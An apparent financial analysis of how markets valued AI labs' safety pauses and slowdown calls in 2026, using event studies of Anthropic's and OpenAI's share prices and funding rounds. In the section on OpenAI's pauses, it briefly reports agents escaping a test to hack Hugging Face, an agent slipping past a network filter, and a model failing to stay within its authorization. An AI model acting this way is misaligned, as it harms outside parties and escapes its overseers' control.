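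However, a stalled lab that has never published a release date could simply say nothing. If only 10% of stalled labs announced a pause, the same share as sound labs, an announcement would leave the chance of a stall at 20%. Secrecy makes a pause hard to verify, but it also gives a stalled lab less reason to fake one. A lab is more likely to need an excuse when investors already expect a new model, or when it is about to raise money and has to explain its plans.

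Legal liability makes some statements more believable. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could expose it to lawsuits. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. Liability gives less support to the company's stated reason, because a delay can have several causes and it is hard to prove that the stated reason wasn't one of them.

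Specific claims help too, if someone can check them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. So far investors have only the company's word for this, but an embedded evaluator could confirm much of it in a few sentences.

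### When danger looks like strength

Investors can also read a pause as a sign of strength, because a model held back as dangerous must be able to do something impressive. On the weekend before Anthropic announced its delay, rumours spread that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company hadn't confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were probably overblown. An investor who believed them might have taken the delay as evidence that Anthropic was further ahead than anyone knew.

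The earlier example can include this possibility. Out of 100 labs, suppose 20 have stalled and are worth $0.6 trillion each, 70 are sound and worth $1.2 trillion, and 10 have made a breakthrough and are worth $2.4 trillion. The average is $1.2 trillion. If half of the stalled labs, 10% of the sound ones and half of those with a breakthrough announce a pause, that makes 10, seven and five labs. Their average value is

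(10 × 0.6 + 7 × 1.2 + 5 × 2.4) / 22 = 1.2

After the pause, investors see a 45% chance of a stall, up from 20%, and a 23% chance of a breakthrough, up from 10%. These changes happen to cancel out, so the share price stays the same. Investors can therefore learn something from a pause even when the share price doesn't move. If 80% of labs with a breakthrough paused, the price would rise by 12%.

In an early case of a lab warning about its own model, OpenAI said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. It released the full model later that year without any obvious disaster. Still, anyone who took the warning as a sign that OpenAI was doing important research would have been right.

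Anthropic sacrificed more when it held back Mythos in 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting from February to June. A stalled lab would have had no such lead to give up. Even a delay in pretraining may suggest strength if the lab is worried about what its current internal models can do.

A breakthrough benefits shareholders only if the lab can sell it. Governments may restrict a model that can break into computer systems, as the White House did when it shut down two Claude models. If restrictions lowered the value of a lab with a breakthrough from $2.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion, the pause in the example would cut the share price by about 7% instead of leaving it unchanged.

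Critics suspect that labs use warnings about danger to advertise. Tech Trenches lists several of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 that came close in time to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove anyone timed them. The list is weak evidence, because Anthropic released models and raised money so often that year that almost any warning would have been close to one or the other.

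### Whether safety hides a shortage of money or computing power

A lab with excellent research might still pause because it can't pay for the next training run or get enough chips, though safety would be a more flattering explanation. The Executive Brief reports that when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, Jen Zhu Scott, who runs Power Dynamics, claimed that the lab was "running out of compute and energy". After the September proposals, 张 described a suspicion that the labs were managing expectations ahead of their share sales.

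A shortage of money doesn't convincingly explain Anthropic's delay in November, because the company had just raised about $80 billion in its IPO. But if OpenAI announced a long pause now, investors would have good reason to ask whether it could afford to continue, because it is losing money and hasn't finished its funding round.

A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out as a reason for the pause. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, which suggests that it didn't have enough under its regular contracts. Its agreement with SpaceXAI also reaches the full rate in December, so a training run in January could use more capacity than one in November. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but an investor couldn't rule it out from the announcement alone. An evaluator could, by confirming that enough computing power was available for a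 November start.

A lab that pauses because it has too few chips can recover when new capacity arrives if its methods are good, so investors might lower its value only a little. A lab that pauses because it is short of cash is in more danger, because a temporary shortage can become permanent if investors refuse to fund it. Calling either pause a safety measure may backfire, since investors who aren't told the real reason may suspect that the research has stalled.

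### Who gains when a shared pause hides weakness

Without a pause, investors would eventually find out which labs had stalled, because those labs' next models would arrive late or disappoint. A sound lab's value would then rise to $1.2 trillion, and a stalled lab's would fall to $0.6 trillion. A shared pause postpones this, and in the meantime both trade at $1.08 trillion. That is 10% less for the sound lab and 80% more for the stalled one than if investors knew which had stalled.

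The difference matters most to labs that need to raise money during the pause. To raise $50 billion, the sound lab has to give up 4.6% of the company instead of 4.2%. The stalled lab also gives up 4.6%, but it would have to give up 8.3% if investors knew about its problems. Its new investors bear the loss when those problems become known. Part of the stalled lab's gain may prove real, though, since it can use the pause to fix its research while its rivals stand still.

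During a shared pause, investors can still learn something from sales figures, departures of researchers and the quality of existing products. They would learn more from published evaluations. If every lab had to pause and take the check described above, a lab that passed would have a 3% chance of having stalled, and its price would rise by about 10%. The price of a lab that failed would fall by 27%. A strong lab should therefore want a shared pause to include published findings on each lab's research, while a weak lab should prefer evaluators who report only to the government.

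## How investors responded when single labs held back in 2026

In the worked examples, a pause by a single lab can lower its value by a fifth, barely change it, or raise it. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back more than once in 2026, and investors had to value each company while it did.

| Case | What the lab held back | How long | What continued | Price or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release of a finished model | February to June | Training, and sales of other models | Implied valuation rose from $380 billion to nearly $1 trillion |
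| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first | Sales and new releases | No new official valuation until November |
| OpenAI, September | Most work on its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end | Sales of existing models | Sought money at $1.4 trillion, raised some at $1.25 trillion |
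| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales and smaller-scale research | Shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement |

Anthropic was still private when it held back Mythos, and OpenAI remains private, so investors repriced them only occasionally. The November delay is the only one by a lab whose shares traded daily.

### A finished model that Anthropic kept from the public

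According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it wouldn't release Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Amodei later said the hold began in February. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

Investors kept backing Anthropic in those months. It raised money at a $380 billion valuation in February and raised more in May, when the public still couldn't use Mythos. By about then, resales of its private shares implied a value of nearly $1 trillion. Revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*.

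Growth that fast would hide almost any loss from the delay. To measure it, an analyst would have to know what investors would have paid if Anthropic had released Mythos in February. Investors may also have seen the April announcement as a sign of strength that mattered more than a few months of lost sales.

Anthropic's rival OpenAI raised its $122 billion in March, during the hold. Anthropic announced its decision only in April, so the decision can't explain why most of OpenAI's investors chose OpenAI.

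Any harm to Anthropic's business may have come later. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead, and its growth slowed that summer. Nobody has shown that the Mythos hold caused the slowdown, and Fable 5 had been on sale since June. But if the hold did contribute, a study of prices in April or May would have missed the harm.

Readers also have to take Amodei's word for the size of the sacrifice. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi responds that the company sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

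### OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke out

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and, according to OpenAI, restarted on 28 August.

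Customers could hardly have noticed OpenAI's pause, since the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol on 22 September. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that Astra drew about 13% of businesses' AI spending, against 8% for Claude Fable. Those figures compare two individual models, and Anthropic sells several others. Still, OpenAI was winning business within weeks of pausing, because the pause delayed later models but not Astra.

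The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

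Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more in the short run than delaying an early stage of training would have, since the model was only weeks from earning money. A day after the Journal's report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64% above its March valuation. The company evidently thought investors would still pay much more than they had in March.

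By mid-November the lab had raised about $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 11% below its target valuation, and was struggling to raise the rest of the money it wanted. People who believe that investors punish a lab for pausing could cite this as evidence.

But AI companies were generally losing value. At the end of November the Nasdaq-100 was still about 13% below its early-October peak, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股收盤／AI股續彈、費半再漲2.7% 標普仍寫金融海嘯以來最差11月*. Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but the IPO price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and restricted stock. OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a quarter, which would have given investors a reason to hesitate even if it had never paused.

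An investor who offered less for OpenAI after its agents hacked other companies may have feared lawsuits, regulation or a worse incident, and cared little about lost training time. The pause could even have reassured that investor. News of each pause came with news of what had prompted it, so one can't tell from OpenAI's valuation how much either mattered.

### When the November essay reached the market

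Anthropic's November delay is easier to study. It followed no incident, and buyers and sellers were setting a price all day.

An event study must first establish when investors learned the news. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), an early report on the essay, is timestamped just before 9:08 a.m. in New York. The Financial Times published the headline of *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026) less than two minutes later. The essay was therefore public at least 22 minutes before the Nasdaq opened at 9:30.

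Anthropic's shares were already up more than 3% in premarket trading at 8:53, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), which doesn't mention the essay. They opened at $96.62, according to MarketBeat. The midday figure comes from finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026).

| Time in New York | Share price | Change from the previous close of $91.88 |
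|---|---|---|
| 8:53 a.m. | More than $94.60 | More than 3% |
| 9:30 a.m., open | $96.62 | 5.2% |
| About 12:50 p.m. | About $101.50 | 10.5% |
| 4:00 p.m., close | $106.45 | 15.9% |

The gain came in three parts of a little under $5 each: before the open, from the open until early afternoon, and in the last three hours or so.

That pattern is odd if the delay caused most of the rise. Traders usually react to a headline about a large company within minutes, and "Anthropic delays its next model" is easy to understand. On that basis, the immediate reaction can't have been much more than the 5.2% gain at the open. If the essay appeared after 8:53, the immediate reaction was probably closer to 2%, because the shares had already risen 3% before it came out.

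Some investors may have needed longer to respond to the essay, which runs to more than 4,000 words, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its proposals for legislation are also harder to value than a six-week delay. The later investors reacted, the harder it would be to separate their reaction from the effects of other news.

### How much of the gain was unusual

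Measuring the essay's effect requires an estimate of what the shares would have done without it. AI shares were recovering from a sell-off that followed a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia lost more than a quarter of its value in November. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* describes 30 November as the second straight session of gains.

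The rebound explains only a small part of Anthropic's rise. The index, Alphabet and cybersecurity returns below come mainly from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), and those for CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, from 聯合新聞網.

| Comparison | Return on 30 November | Anthropic's extra gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
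| S&P 500 | 0.65% | 15.2 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% | 14.4 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 2.74% | 13.1 |
| Nebius | 6.6% | 9.3 |
| Alphabet | 7.35% | 8.5 |
| CoreWeave | 8.6% | 7.3 |

The companies at the bottom of the table look more like Anthropic, but they had news of their own. The investment bank Jefferies had ranked Google's Gemini Neon among the top frontier models, and Bloomberg had reported that CoreWeave had obtained a $4.3 billion loan. Using either company as the benchmark would probably overstate how much Anthropic's shares should have gained.

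Anthropic had traded too briefly for anyone to estimate its β. If β were 2 against the Nasdaq Composite, the expected return would be 2.9% and the abnormal return 13.0%. The market alone could explain the rise only if β were about 11, which isn't plausible for any ordinary share.

A 13% abnormal return was less remarkable for Anthropic than it would have been for most companies of its size, because its shares had been swinging wildly. On 25 November they fell to $73.85 before closing 12% above that low, and in the next session, on 27 November, they rose 11%. If their daily returns were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8%, which is only a guess, an abnormal return of at least 13% in either direction would occur on about one day in ten.

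The delay itself may also have lowered the price. At the 12% discount rate used earlier, delaying all profits by six weeks reduces a company's value by 1.3%, or about $16 billion for Anthropic at the previous close. The company's market value rose by about $190 billion that day, so a $16 billion loss could easily have been undetectable.

The result makes a disastrous reaction hard to believe. The table shows how much all other news would have had to raise the price for the shares to still finish 15.9% higher.

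| Loss caused by the announcement | Rise that other news would have had to cause |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9% |
| 1.3% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 20% | 45% |

A 20% loss is very unlikely on these figures. A 5% loss is also unlikely but not absurd, given the 11% rise in the previous session.

### News that competed with the delay

The encryption rumours are the best alternative explanation. After a weekend of talk about a breakthrough, Reuters reported on 30 November that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considers the rumours the most important of several causes.

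Other share prices that day fit his explanation. The cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10.1% and 8.3%. Several companies tied to cryptocurrencies, which rely on encryption, fell on a day when most technology shares rose. Coinbase lost 2.9% and Strategy 2.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Fear that AI could break encryption could explain all these moves, while a delay to Anthropic's pretraining gives investors no obvious reason to sell Coinbase.

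Something similar happened three days later, on 3 December, when eight technology companies, including Anthropic, urged organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption quickly. Anthropic had by then published four papers on theoretical attacks against two widely used cryptographic algorithms. Cybersecurity shares jumped and Bitcoin fell about 11%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. Anthropic's shares rose 8.3%, from $111.78 to $121.04. Hopes that the company would join the Nasdaq-100 may have contributed, but encryption news seems able to move the shares by several percent without news of a pause.

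Index funds probably helped raise the price too. MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes after the close on 30 November, and index funds do much of their buying near the close on such days, which could explain some of the late gain. About 376 million shares were traded, 27% more than in an average session, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. If index funds did all the extra trading, they bought about 80 million shares, worth roughly $8 billion.

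However, MSCI had announced the date 10 days earlier, so other traders had time to buy first and sell to the funds at the close. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise, either. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, The Standard reports. If index funds had pushed Anthropic's price too high, it should have dropped back once they stopped buying. It slipped about 2% before the market opened on 1 December but closed 5% above the 30 November price a day later. More encryption news may have hidden a reversal, so this test isn't conclusive.

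New analyst ratings look less important because investors had already had time to act on them. MarketBeat dates several favourable ones, including a $300 price target from Arete Research, between 19 and 25 November. Jeff Pu of GF Securities estimated that annualized revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, and his estimate may have been more recent. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

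Monday's gain is measured from $91.88, a price that already included Friday's 11% rise, so Friday's rise can't have caused that gain directly. But the recovery began before the essay, and investors who had seen the shares fall below the IPO price may simply have kept buying them back.

A few hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal for flexible limits on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The proposal didn't commit OpenAI to delaying its next model, so it gave investors little reason to change their forecasts for the coming months. But an investor who took it as a sign that OpenAI might slow down too would have worried less about Anthropic losing ground.

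### How much of the essay was new

The essay alone contained several pieces of information, some of them already public. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. If investors had assumed 30 days, the essay's "at least six weeks" added 12 more. Delaying all profits by 12 days lowers their present value by less than 0.4%, so investors who had read the prospectus had little reason to sell because of the delay's length, unless they now expected it to last well beyond January.

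The staff moves and the 14-day rule may have mattered more, since both could slow the company down for longer than six weeks.

Amodei also argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, UA.News reports. The law he proposes would extend part of one lab's pause to other labs. It might suit Anthropic especially well, because the company has already adopted some of the practices and its rivals would have to catch up.

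If investors had thought the essay made such a law likely, they would have had a reason to buy Anthropic and sell its rivals. Alphabet's 7.35% rise shows no sign of such selling, though the Jefferies note could have outweighed a small loss from the essay. Lotz reports that pressure for new restrictions was building in Washington before the essay, so one more call for them probably didn't change the odds much.

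Few market reports attributed any of the rise to the safety measures. One exception, 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), reports that Amodei's safety framework and the encryption work eased some investors' concerns about how responsibly Anthropic develops its models, but it names no such investors. One automated MarketBeat alert listed the delay as neutral news, and another, published after the shares had gained 15.9%, listed it as negative.

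Tech Trenches admits that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, but concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". The day's trading supports only a weaker claim, that any cost investors saw was small enough for other news to outweigh it. They may well have seen a small cost and bought the shares anyway because of the encryption rumours.

### Whether money moved to rivals

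If investors had moved money because of the delay, Alphabet would have been the obvious choice. Its shares trade on the same exchange, and the Jefferies note gave investors reason to think Google could take customers from Anthropic during the delay.

Alphabet's shares rose, but Anthropic's rose twice as much. A shift of money from Anthropic to Alphabet should have made Anthropic's shares fall, or at least rise less than Alphabet's. Some shareholders may still have made that trade, since every share bought that day came from a seller. The closing prices only show that buyers were keener than sellers for both companies.

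Better evidence may arrive in February 2027. Large US investment managers must report many of their shareholdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Those filings will show whether managers who bought Anthropic at the IPO had sold it by the end of December and whether they had increased their Alphabet holdings, but not why or exactly when they traded.

OpenAI was struggling to complete its funding round in late November, a month after Anthropic told investors about its delay. OpenAI was the natural alternative to Anthropic for new investment, so investors who disliked the delay evidently weren't turning to it in large enough numbers to complete the round.

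OpenAI's pauses may have led some investors to put money into Anthropic instead, but the companies differed in too many ways to establish this. Anthropic and its shareholders raised $81.3 billion in November, while OpenAI, after pausing in September and shelving a model, couldn't quickly raise $20 billion. But Anthropic was delaying a model too. It also offered shares that investors could sell at any time, and its losses were much smaller than OpenAI's.

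### Why a six-week delay is a poor guide to a long halt

Both labs were in strong positions when they paused. When Anthropic began its November delay, it had a well-regarded model on sale, two more about to launch or newly launched, and a very large IPO under way or just completed. OpenAI paused in August with Astra nearly ready. A lab that was falling behind and short of cash would have had more to lose and might not have paused at all. These cases therefore probably overstate how tolerant investors would be of a pause by a typical lab.

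Fast growth also helped. Anthropic added $10 billion of annualized revenue in October alone. When a company grows that fast, investors can lower their forecasts for the next model a little and still value the company more highly than they did a month earlier, which they couldn't do if its sales were flat.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is tiny by the standards of people who want a real halt. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to help negotiate an international agreement.

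At a 12% discount rate, delaying all profits by five years would lower their present value by 43%, compared with 1.3% for a six-week delay. A lab that stopped alone for five years could lose far more, since rivals would overtake it and it would still have to pay for computing. It could lose less if it earned a lot from its existing models in the early years. What happened to Anthropic's shares on 30 November is not evidence for either outcome over the other.

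If Anthropic extended the delay in January, it would be a better test of how investors respond. By then analysts will have about 30 more trading sessions to judge how the shares normally move, and an extension would give investors new information. But an announcement on 5 January would be almost as hard to interpret as the last one, because up to 303 million previously restricted shares could become eligible for sale that day, according to EconoTimes.

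## How markets responded to calls for an industry-wide slowdown in 2026

Chip shares fell sharply on Monday 14 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress over the weekend. Several of the companies that buy the most chips gained. The labs never paused together that year, so this was the closest investors came to pricing an actual coordinated pause.

### From the essay to Monday's close

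On Friday 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year. He said questions about safety made it an "ill-advised moment" for a listing. Fortune published the interview the next day, according to *SoftBank-Aktie unter Druck* (2026), and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that same day. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed Amodei's whole plan, as Outlook India points out, and Musk didn't mention any policy.

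On Sunday, President Trump likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said he wanted the United States to stay in the lead, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Investors therefore knew before Monday's trading that the president opposed a slowdown.

The selling began in Asia, where SoftBank closed 10.7% lower in Tokyo, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. In New York, Nvidia lost 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed down 5.9%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Every company in the index fell, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026). The data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius were down more than 6% at one point, ynet reported.

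The table shows some of the day's other moves. The Microsoft and Alphabet figures are late-morning prices from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Teradyne (chip-testing equipment) | −13.3% |
| SoftBank | −10.7% |
| Arm (chip design) | −9.7% |
| Intel | −6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% |
| AMD | −4% |
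| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Microsoft, late morning | +1.6% |
| Alphabet, late morning | almost +2% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday (software) | +4% to +7.4% |

AMD has traded long enough for analysts to estimate its β. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Sinks 5.94% to $485.46* puts it at 1.79, so AMD would normally fall about 0.9% when the market falls 0.5%. That leaves an abnormal return of roughly −3%.

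Chip shares were already volatile, though. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026) reports another 6% fall in the chip index during trading on 18 August. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause around then, so even August may not show how the index behaves without news of a slowdown.

### Who stood to lose from slower spending

The day's largest losses were among companies that depend on the AI industry continuing to expand. Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, fell more than 8%, and two other equipment makers, ASML and Applied Materials, fell more than 7%. A chipmaker that expects flat orders can fill them with its existing machines, so a slowdown would hurt equipment makers even more than it would hurt Nvidia.

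Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that the big cloud companies could gain if AI progress slows. He said they could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have", so their spending would fall while revenue kept rising. Amazon's cash flow similarly surged after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses.

Microsoft's rise fits this explanation well. It owns part of OpenAI, and its chief executive had backed Amodei's call, so investors had little reason to think it would benefit from OpenAI slowing down. Alphabet's rise could have either cause. Google DeepMind's chief executive had spoken in favour of pacing, but Outlook India reports that DeepMind wasn't endorsing Amodei's call for an industry slowdown. Some buyers may have expected Google to gain ground while its rivals slowed down.

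Amazon fits this pattern less well, since it spends as heavily as the others but was down about 1.6% that morning. OpenAI's decision not to list could delay most of Amazon's promised investment, but that isn't obviously bad for Amazon's shareholders. Meta was down more than 1.4% in early trading and up about as much by late morning, so all of these morning prices are weak evidence.

About 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 14 September. If the rest of the market had stayed flat that day, AI-linked shares would have lost only about 1.2% on average. Investors mostly sold the industry's suppliers rather than abandoning AI as a whole.

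### Oil, interest rates and fear of AI

Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023. Oil settled at $105.68 a barrel after new attacks in the Middle East. Traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Higher rates lower the present value of distant profits, which hurts fast-growing companies most.

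But many software shares rose, even though higher rates should have hurt software companies too. The Standard explains that investors had been selling these shares for fear that AI companies would take business from software companies. Slower AI progress would give software companies more time. Some of the rise may have been an ordinary rebound, but it is probably the best sign in the day's prices that investors expected AI progress to slow somewhat.

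Fear of AI itself had also been growing. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the previous week, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that he put the risk of advanced AI killing everyone at more than 10%. Asianet Newsable reported in *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* that Giuseppe Sette of the research firm Reflexivity suspected the labs had narrowly avoided a disaster.

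If that fear had been the main cause, shares should have fallen earlier and more widely. AMD fell 3.4% on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, but regained about 2.5% on Friday. On Monday, more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Cybersecurity shares gained, as they might if investors expected more attacks by AI. Fear could still have contributed indirectly by making people think governments were more likely to impose a slowdown.

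### OpenAI's postponed listing

That weekend, SoftBank was expecting to own about 13% of OpenAI after a payment due on 1 October, and a listing would have made those shares easier to sell or borrow against. In June, lenders had balked at a loan of at least $6 billion backed by SoftBank's stake because they found it hard to price a company with no public market value, according to Quartz (2026).

SoftBank's shares had already fallen about as far on news about OpenAI alone. The April figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the June one from The Decoder (2026).

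| Date | News about OpenAI | SoftBank's fall |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | A report on its revenue | nearly 10% |
| 26 June | A report that it might delay its listing to 2027 | 13% |
| 14 September | No listing in 2026, and calls for a slowdown | 10.7% |

The postponed listing could therefore explain most of SoftBank's fall in September. But investors had known since June that a delay was likely, so Altman's statement should have moved the price less than the original report did. SoftBank also owns most of Arm, which investors could expect to suffer along with other chip companies. Both of SoftBank's earlier falls also came on days when technology shares were generally weak.

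Listing a year late doesn't by itself reduce OpenAI's profits, so if the price fell because of the delay, investors probably took it as a sign of something worse. Yugo Tsuboi of Daiwa Securities said people worried that OpenAI might be worth less than they had thought. The Decoder reported in June that advisers wanted to delay the listing because technology markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had done badly since its IPO. OpenAI was also losing a lot of money, and the number of ChatGPT users had stopped growing. Investors who remembered this in September had reason to doubt that safety was the only reason for the delay.

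Weekend prices on Hyperliquid, the crypto exchange, seem to separate the effect of the calls for a slowdown from the effect of OpenAI's postponed listing. 张 reported that the OpenAI contract fell 7% and the Anthropic contract 2.8%. Both labs had called for slower progress, but only OpenAI had postponed its listing. On the simplest reading, the calls lowered each contract by 2.8%, and the postponement lowered OpenAI's by another 4.2 percentage points.

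This market is far too thin to support such a precise estimate. The Anthropic contract, which caps open positions at $7.5 million, once traded 13.6% above its reference price, a gap almost five times the weekend's fall. Other news also affected the two labs differently. Anthropic reportedly disclosed a second profitable quarter on the Sunday, and might have expected to raise money more easily without OpenAI listing at the same time.

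Lenders seemed calmer than shareholders. The day after the sell-off, SoftBank was reported to have secured an $11.87 billion loan for its OpenAI investment, more than the $10 billion it had sought (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). This is weak evidence of how lenders viewed the slowdown, because they had probably agreed to most of the loan before the weekend.

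### What analysts thought a slowdown would cost

Analysts disagreed about whether the industry's growth depends on better models. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank thought it did, saying that AI and chip shares were priced for strong demand and "a relentless pace of technological progress", so even a possible delay could make investors sell. Matt Maley of Miller Tabak also thought it made sense for investors to lose enthusiasm if returns on AI came later, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026).

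Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote was more worried about debt. If the race slows, she asked, "Who pays for all that infrastructure?" The leases, loans and power contracts would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly than expected. That week, Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown* reported the research firm Bernstein's view that CoreWeave was the company most at risk.

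Others thought demand from existing models would sustain the industry. Justin Post and Nitin Bansal of Bank of America expected the debate to hurt sentiment but still forecast several years of strong demand for AI capacity. Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears "overblown" and thought a slower build-out could eventually make AI companies more profitable. Dan Ives dismissed the episode as "noise" and suggested that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up.

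Much of this disagreement is about how the industry uses its chips. Suppose 40% of purchases are for training and a slowdown cuts those purchases by a quarter. Total purchases then fall by 10%, unless purchases for running existing models grow by about 17%. If training accounts for only 20% of purchases, growth of about 6% is enough to offset the same cut.

The effect also depends on what slows down. 金融界 distinguishes between releasing models less often, holding training runs at their current size, and cutting spending on data centres. Releasing models less often might only delay some sales, while cutting data-centre spending would reduce orders for all the industry's suppliers. Amodei had asked for slower gains in capability, which could lead to any of these.

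Some analysts doubted that the labs would slow down. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead. Luria noted that no lab had announced a halt to training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Michael Burry called the warnings "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth". If many investors agreed with Burry, chip shares may have fallen mainly because they thought the boom was already fading, not because they expected a pause for safety.

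Talk of pacing also spooked some start-ups that rely on the labs' models, Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A start-up may have planned its product around a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has more to lose from a delay than a large company that uses Claude for routine work. Despite any such worry, Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in October.

### The recovery and the larger fall in October

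Trump kept up his opposition after Sunday's remarks, posting that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. China's foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering". A slowdown backed by both governments therefore looked unlikely, although they were planning to hold AI safety talks that month.

Prices recovered within two weeks. Around 25 September the Nasdaq-100 stood at about 30,680, according to index levels published with Moadel (2026), *Neocloud Stocks Fall as Selling Extends After a Week of Research Notes*. That was 5% above its close on 14 September and higher than before the essay. AMD was trading at $606.82 on 28 September, even after falling nearly 4% that day, according to NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%*. That was roughly 18% above its close of about $516 on the Friday before the essay. AMD's shares were up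 even though OpenAI, a leading lab, had by then paused most work on its most capable models.

The companies that rent out computing power were slower to recover. CoreWeave was still falling on 25 September, when it lost about 3%.

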